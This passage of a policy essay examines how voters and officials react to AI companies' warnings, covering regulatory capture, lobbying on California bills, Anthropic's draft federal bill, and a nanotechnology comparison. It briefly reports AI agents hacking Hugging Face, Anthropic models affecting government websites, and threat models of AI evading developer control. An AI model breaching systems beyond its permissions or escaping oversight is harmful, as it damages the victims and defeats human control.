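A warning can make people worry without making them act. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025 to find out which messages would be most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages about six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

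The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents saw each message a little more than three times on average. A message's score is positive if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and zero if they picked it equally often as each. The method makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call all of them important.

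Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract says it came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Some themes scored poorly because of a single message. Mental health did badly mostly because people disliked a message in which the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt reality. Its other two messages averaged about zero.

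Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction with three ideas from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test did not measure any of them. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition. The test also compared messages only with each other, so the one that came last may still persuade some people.

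Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they have no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. They do have a reason to look for an alternative, because they argue that years of prominent extinction warnings produced little public pressure for regulation. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

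#### An incident instead of an executive

The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on four days in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophic risk seem plausible. Liberals found this "fairly convincing", but conservatives did not.

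Before the August sessions, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of that incident, which most participants had not heard about. The effect was "sizable", and many participants were horrified. The July groups had treated catastrophic risk as conjecture, but the August groups did not find it implausible, and mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*.

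The result suggests that people discount an executive's prediction more than an event that has already happened. It also fits the message test, because an incident gives people something concrete to think about. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and added an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. The firm's summary doesn't give the number of participants, name a client, or specify whether the same people attended both rounds. The incident may explain most of the result, but focus groups cannot show how much.

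The participants' politics may matter as well. Musk, Altman and Amodei are famous, and people have opinions about them unrelated to their financial interest in AI. Conservatives who rejected the July message could have been discounting a sales pitch, or objecting to something one of the three had said about politics. They did not reject all regulation, since participants in July supported the six policies Engagious described whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

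The incident also had an advantage in credibility over the executives' warnings because Hugging Face, the victim, could confirm parts of the story, so listeners did not have to rely on OpenAI. Engagious could have tested whether the event itself or the absence of a speaker with a stake in the matter made the difference by describing the same incident in Altman's words.

### Testing the seller's motive

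None of these studies isolates the effect of a speaker's commercial interest. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme. The Institute for Family Studies tested messages drawn from several prominent people with strong opinions about AI, but such people make different arguments, so comparing their messages would not isolate the effect of their motives.

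A better experiment would keep the warning and the speaker the same and change only what the speaker stands to gain. Participants might read a statement by an invented computer scientist who says that a new AI system could escape human control. Inventing the speaker would keep participants' existing opinions of Musk from affecting their answers. Half of these participants, chosen at random, would learn that she owns shares in the company that makes the system, and the other half that she has no financial ties to AI. Another group would read no warning, to show how much danger people expect without one.

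The researchers would then ask participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how honest and knowledgeable the scientist seemed, how powerful they thought the system was, and whether they would buy the product or invest in the company. The shareholder should be less convincing than the independent scientist if people treat warnings as sales pitches, and more convincing if they treat them as admissions. If warnings do sell AI, people who read one should be more interested in the product or the shares than people who did not, even if they don't believe in the catastrophe.

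The experiment should also vary the kind of warning, since a prediction of superintelligence makes a product look more impressive than an admission that it deceives its users. This would require a large sample. If 50% of people believed a warning from the shareholder and 55% believed the same warning from the independent scientist, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To detect whether the gap between the two speakers is 5 points larger for one kind of warning than for the other, they would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups. The total, roughly 12,500, is somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi had in all three of their experiments combined.

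### Fear without priority

Even people who expect a catastrophe rarely rank AI among their most important issues. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. While 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, 25% thought this but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction was likely and named AI.

In these figures, about 7% (2 out of 27) of voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else, a comparison Jain's headline does not make. The published percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or nothing at all. Either way, thinking that AI will probably end humanity had little to do with treating it as a political priority.

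People may not fully believe what they tell pollsters. Saying that extinction is likely has no consequences for respondents, and some may say it to express a general dislike of AI. A person who seriously expected everyone to die would presumably care more about that than about petrol prices. The message test also fits this interpretation, since extinction came last when people had to choose what would move them to act.

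However, people may also leave AI off the list because they don't think that they or their government can do much about it. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Even voters who were frightened of AI had little reason to think that choosing a party would help. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

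People outside the United States also gave AI low priority, even when the question wasn't limited to extinction. In the five countries the Seismic Foundation surveyed, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Many people apparently think of AI as something that makes other problems worse, so a voter who names unemployment may have AI in mind.

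The Argument's survey also took place before Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the most widely reported AI incidents of the year. By the end of October, more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. But these voters may still choose a candidate for other reasons. A pollster would have to repeat The Argument's question about people's two most important issues to find out whether the autumn's warnings turned fear into a political priority.

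## How policymakers treat warnings from the industry

Legislators and officials have to decide what to require of AI companies. These companies both warn officials about the dangers of AI and lobby them about the rules, so some officials suspect that the warnings are part of the lobbying.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A government can help an industry by subsidizing its firms, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Firms tend to get their way because each has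 a lot at stake, while each customer loses too little to justify a campaign.

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean that alarming warnings lead to licences, tests and audits that only large companies can afford. Suppose these duties cost every company $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, no company would pay more than 4%, and small companies would gain an advantage over large ones. Whether the accusation is right therefore depends heavily on which companies a law covers.

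How policymakers treat warnings from the industry does not depend on whether the warnings are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI and described chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. Andreessen invests in AI startups, so he also had an interest in the argument.

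### From the 2023 hearing to actual bills

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He told the senators that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and proposed a new federal agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. He also wanted safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with the Senate for regulation.

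Stigler would have expected an established firm to request a licence. But Altman also told the senators that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source developers, and that he held no equity in OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, told them he supported a new agency, and IBM told them it opposed one. By September the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had proposed their own licensing scheme.

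Altman did not stay with the idea. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Across 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on three proposals:

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it |
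| A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Did not endorse it | Endorsed it |

SB 1047 would have been a poor way to crush startups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models would have had to test them and keep a way to shut them down, and would have faced liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote that these rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

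Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to remove a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of these changes, and Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the bill "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exempting small firms addresses the accusation of regulatory capture, but it could leave dangerous smaller models unregulated.

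SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and most of these duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

The companies have also spent money on the dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

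The lobbying records of OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit well with the accusation that their warnings were a plan to burden small rivals. A company with that plan should have welcomed laws that required testing, but OpenAI resisted the one that came closest to passing, which would have spared small rivals anyway. Anthropic's record fits slightly better because it supported regulation more often, but the laws it supported also exempted small companies. A critic could reply that both companies wanted weak federal rules in place of strict state ones. That is a plausible account of OpenAI's lobbying and fits Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, but it is a different accusation, because a company that wants weak rules has little reason to frighten legislators.

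### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic faced both charges at once. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

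David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, objected that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

A rough calculation supports him. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an average of 40% of that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Many startups can raise that much, and computing keeps getting cheaper. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would solve most of the problem.

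Supporters of regulation thought the draft was too weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim explains that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm from failing to block it. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and would not let the department set standards as the technology changed. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment, but concludes that Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its concern for safety.

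Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the company had taken the risk threshold from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws. The threshold does come from California law, but the draft used it for a different purpose. SB 53 uses the figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft used it to limit when the government could intervene, so a high number protected the developer.

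Mowshowitz had earlier written that Anthropic seemed to fear a government that enforced rules against Anthropic more than one that could not enforce rules against anyone. The company had some reason to fear this. According to ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the Pentagon barred the use of Anthropic's model in early 2026 during their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. After that, a company might want limits on government power even if it sincerely believed its warnings. The draft is therefore good evidence that Anthropic protected its interests when it wrote rules, but weaker evidence about why it warns of AI risk.

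### Opposite uses of the same interest

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly capable AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that California's SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

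President Trump went further than Sacks, who had questioned a company's motives, and denied the danger itself. According to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, two days after that essay appeared and on the day chip shares fell. The company's motives cannot settle whether the danger is real.

Senator Bernie Sanders finds warnings about AI more believable when they come from people connected to the industry. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Sanders wrote that AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The word "admit" implies that they are speaking against their own interests. That description fits researchers who gave up their jobs better than those who stayed, and Sanders cited both.

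Sanders does not leave the choice of remedy to the companies. The bill he announced with Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The firm polls for progressive causes. Its question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result cannot show how many people wanted both.

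Some writers on the left accept that AI companies' warnings are self-interested and still want regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell its shares when it asked for a slowdown. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The theory of regulatory capture supports their conclusion better than Trump's. If companies bend rules to suit themselves, someone else should write them, and legislators can ask independent experts whether the danger is real.

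Many members of Congress seem to distrust both the companies' reassurances and their motives. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) collected complaints from both parties. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, objected to the warnings themselves and wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Another Republican, John Curtis, thought AI executives were out of touch and bad at selling the benefits of their technology. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objected to letting the companies decide what to do about the danger, saying that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe.

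Anthropic also lost credibility with officials over how it disclosed actual incidents. Curi reports that Amodei attended a White House meeting in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and then published an account on a Friday evening. One official said Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. If a company tells officials about a hypothetical catastrophe before an actual incident, they have good reason to wonder how it chooses what to disclose.

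### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies (a practice that a later section examines).
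- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people.
- The government would help to control the pace of frontier development.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. This goes well beyond the draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

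Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) worry about such claims. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, they studied 31 prominent texts about AI, by enthusiasts, critics and people who feared catastrophe, and concluded that many rest on assumptions about the future that leave less room for democratic choice. A legislator who accepts that a pause is impossible will not consider the bill from Sanders and Casar. The study examined texts rather than their readers, so it cannot show whether legislators accept that claim.

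The proposal would burden Anthropic, which told the public that it had already delayed some releases and put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But the leading company could keep its lead if every developer had to wait equally long. If Anthropic finished a model 100 days before a rival and each then waited 75 days, Anthropic would still start on the next model 100 days earlier. It would lose ground only if the rival used the time to learn from Anthropic's work. A law would also make rivals pay for precautions that Anthropic already takes. That would help Anthropic's business, but a company that sincerely believed its own warnings would want the same law, because a developer that slows down alone may be overtaken.

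Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative *National Review* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Yet on the same day Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before going further. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that its duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not suit the many small, specialized models that businesses use. This objection is serious if a law covers those models, but weak if it covers only a few frontier developers.

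VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws, only a voluntary agreement that the companies had signed at the White House on 29 September. By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Unlike Anthropic's October draft, none of them would override stronger state laws.

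### What national security practitioners believe

A confidential survey may show what officials think better than public statements do, because politicians have voters to please. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% had served in the US government or were still serving, with a median of ten years' experience. The respondents included military officers, civilian officials and technical experts.

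The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, which is a different claim. It also reports that 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

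The most quoted result is that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure includes people who gave the same answer to both, so it does not mean 61% thought the risk was too high.

Some respondents doubted that the government could judge what companies told it. One wrote that policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another thought that policymakers' ignorance made them too reliant on industry claims and let companies shape policy for profit. Cybersecurity Dive describes this as a fear of regulatory capture. This route to capture differs from the one Sacks describes. Officials who cannot test a model may believe a company that exaggerates the danger or one that plays it down.

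The survey's practitioners were not a random sample of officials, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. Even with a random sample of 111, the 61% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A larger sample reduces chance errors but doesn't correct for who agrees to take part, although the institute's foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the project. The comments about hype came from individual respondents, and the percentages measure fear of AI rather than trust in the companies.

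### Europe and its own champion

When European officials negotiated the EU's AI Act, they had to judge the companies' interests. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before to keep its general-purpose systems from being treated as high-risk by default. On 24 May 2023, eight days after calling for AI licensing at a US Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days.

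The strongest resistance to regulating general-purpose models then came from Mistral, a small French startup founded in spring 2023. It argued that strict duties would protect the American giants, which is the usual charge of regulatory capture. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, helped make its case. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final act did impose duties, with heavier ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

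In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that lighter rules would help Europe compete with companies like Microsoft. The governments had been alert to large firms' interest in strict rules, but a small firm had an equally obvious interest in weak ones.

The British government has been more receptive to the warnings. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis endorsed it. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so accepting the warnings has not yet required him to impose anything on the companies.

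### Evidence, party and public pressure

Officials have reacted quickly to incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that by 3 August, a Republican and a Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee had requested a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Officials didn't need to trust OpenAI's predictions to do this, since an official who thought the company was merely careless would have asked for the same records.

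Policymakers' responses to these warnings depend less on party than the contrast between Trump and Sanders suggests. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, worked together on AI in 2023, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on frontier AI in July 2026. The bigger division among Republicans has been between the White House and members of Congress who want rules for AI.

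Trump's position changed during the autumn. After the "hoax" remark, he hosted the signing of the voluntary agreement and set up a task force on AI. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He accepted some limits, but probably not the kind of law that Amodei or Sanders wanted.

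Several things could explain the change. More AI incidents had come to light, and Trump had discussed AI with China's president. The midterm elections were also approaching, and most of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. After the elections, Londono (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that new members were eager for strict rules but would need to get them past a possible veto. These influences came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell from their order which one mattered.

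Public statements are also poor evidence of belief. A senator who calls a warning an admission may have wanted to restrain technology companies all along, and an adviser who calls it regulatory capture may have opposed regulation before hearing it. Nobody has published a record of how far the same officials trusted AI companies before and after the events of 2026. The institute's survey could supply part of that record. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face incident. If the institute surveyed the same people again with the same questions, plus one on whether they believe the companies, it could see whether the incidents had changed their minds.

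## Nanotechnology: which warnings lasted and which did not

Nanotechnology is work with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Around 2000 its promoters promised it would transform industry and medicine, and people who wanted the field to succeed also issued two warnings about it. The first was that tiny self-replicating machines might destroy life on Earth, but scientists and officials had mostly stopped discussing this within a few years. The second was that manufactured particles might poison people who breathed or swallowed them, and governments have funded research on this risk ever since.

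### Grey goo

The first warning came from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists what Drexler expected from them, including manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and the colonization of the solar system.

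Assemblers could also build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copied itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material. He called the result of such machines escaping and consuming the living world "grey goo".

Drexler thought people could manage this danger and used it to argue for research, writing in 2003 that the potential for abuse made "vigorous research by the U.S. and its allies imperative". Leo Szilard had reasoned the same way about the atomic bomb, and AI companies later did so about superintelligence. The physicist Richard Jones, who took part in the debates over nanotechnology, found it curious that the people with the grandest hopes for the field did so much to publicize its worst dangers. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about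 contemporary technoscience?*, Jones (2011) borrows an explanation from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who argued that debating the ethics of an extreme future makes that future seem more likely.

The grey goo warning reached a wide audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy compared nanobots, microscopic robots, with bombs: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, which made his essay hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

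In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press and found 183 in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They attribute part of the increase to Joy's essay. But the US government also launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, so we cannot tell from the counts how much of the increase came from the essay and how much from the initiative's funding.

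### Drexler against Smalley

The initiative's budget grew from $270 million at its start to $961 million by 2004. Its organizers told the public in a brochure that the goal was "unprecedented control over the material world". They adopted Drexler's sweeping promise but rejected the machines he proposed. Their most famous ally was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules made of 60 carbon atoms.

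Smalley published two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a machine could control a reaction only by holding every atom near the reaction site. There would not be room for enough "fingers" to do this, because the fingers would be made of atoms too. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger that held it and not come off.

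*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between the two men in December 2003. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would bring whole molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, also work without fingers.

Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a silicon crystal. He said a machine that worked without water would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler said he meant something more like a factory, with computers and conveyors in place of enzymes. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

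In his last letter to Eric Drexler, Richard Smalley wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children." Schoolchildren in the Houston area had written essays for him about nanotechnology. Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

Smalley was right that Drexler could not show that a useful range of reactions would work reliably, but this did not prove that they wouldn't. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to do, and it recommended experiments.

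#### What was at stake for funding

Smalley had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme, and Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of its dangers threatened public support. Drexler accused him of trying to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility". Bennett and Sarewitz suggest, in what they admit is speculation, that scientists had to call self-replicating machines impossible because, if the machines were possible, there would be a strong case for giving up some research, which scientists could not accept. Smalley's interest in funding is a reason to discount his reassurance, but it doesn't show that his chemistry was wrong.

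Companies also had an interest in the dispute. An early version of the 2003 law that expanded federal nanotechnology funding called for a study of whether Drexler's "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The final version limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. According to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study of molecular manufacturing.

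The article is sympathetic to Drexler and argues that politicians were funding his vision. One congressman who supported the law spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". If the article is right, established scientists were benefiting from excitement about Drexler's machines while denying that anyone could build them. *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a similar contradiction, in which enthusiasts called nanotechnology revolutionary when they discussed its benefits and familiar when someone asked about its risks.

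The grey goo warning therefore gives only partial support to the idea that warnings sell a technology. It spread widely and made nanotechnology seem powerful, but the companies with products to sell did not want to be associated with it. From mid-2000, German business journalists blamed visions of nanorobots for deterring investors by making the technology look distant and uncertain.

The reason may be what the companies were selling. In 2003 nanotechnology products were mostly sunscreen, stain-resistant trousers and computer components, and warnings about a machine that could consume the biosphere did not help sell them. An AI company that warns about superintelligence is describing a stronger version of its own product, so the warning can also serve as advertising.

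#### Drexler's retreat

By the time of his exchange with Smalley, Drexler was describing factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that could survive and copy themselves in the wild. A desktop factory that relied on outside materials and instructions would be simpler and more efficient, and it could not spread on its own. Phoenix and Drexler thought people should worry more about deliberate misuse, such as a new arms race.

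Drexler told *Nature* that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but he had changed his mind about how likely an accident was and how useful it was to talk about one. After that, hardly anyone with standing in the field had a reason to keep the warning going, because mainstream scientists had always rejected it and Drexler's supporters now found it embarrassing.

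### Colvin's warning about particles

Vicki Colvin, another chemist at Rice and the director of its Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology, gave a different warning to the Science Committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2003. Michael Crichton had recently published *Prey*, a novel about swarms of predatory nanobots, and she said such stories distracted people from less exciting but more real problems.

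She worried that a material can behave differently in very small pieces. A silver bracelet is harmless, she said, but people who swallow too much nanoscale silver turn blue. Many people were already putting nanoscale particles on their skin in sunscreen, and she said "no one knows" whether this was a cause for concern.

Researchers had little reason to study nanotechnology's environmental effects. When the US Environmental Protection Agency invited proposals in 2002, it received more than a hundred for uses of nanotechnology and only a handful for studies of its environmental effects. The grants for those studies were much smaller. Colvin guessed that less than 1% of the nearly $1 billion the government would spend on nanotechnology that year would go to studying its effects on society and the environment. She asked Congress to aim for 3–5%, as the Human Genome Project had done.

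Colvin had a stake in the industry's success. The government had given her centre the job of removing obstacles to selling nanotechnology, and she presented her warning as advice to the industry. She said the "real losers" from asbestos and the pesticide DDT were the businesses that later faced claims for damages. She thought public fear could ruin nanotechnology companies even if the particles proved harmless.

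The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who testified at the same hearing, was more alarmed about a distant technology that he admired than about products already on sale. He discussed self-replicating machines at length and described "police" nanobots that could fight the dangerous ones, but he thought existing rules were good enough for nanoparticles. He too recommended spending 3–5% on research into wider effects. Later that year, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) complained that Smalley was denying "both the promise and the peril" of assemblers.

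### How safety became a research programme

The Rice centre opened in 2001 to find medical and environmental uses for nanotechnology. Its staff soon found that environmental engineers used the word "implications" to mean harm to people and nature, while many nanotechnologists used it to mean harm to nanotechnology if the public became frightened and Congress cut funding. Fellow scientists, funders and university leaders tried to stop Colvin and her colleague Mark Wiesner from speaking about harm to people and nature because they feared it would damage the field. Colvin stopped receiving some invitations, and her former thesis adviser asked whether she realized what she was doing.

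This opposition made Colvin's warning more credible, since she was risking her reputation among the people who judged her work. But she also gained from the warning. The Environmental Protection Agency soon put its nanotechnology money, about $5 million a year, into studying possible harms. Colvin later said she had in effect written the agency's call for proposals. Around 2004 she moved her laboratory into this research.

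#### Buckyballs and fish

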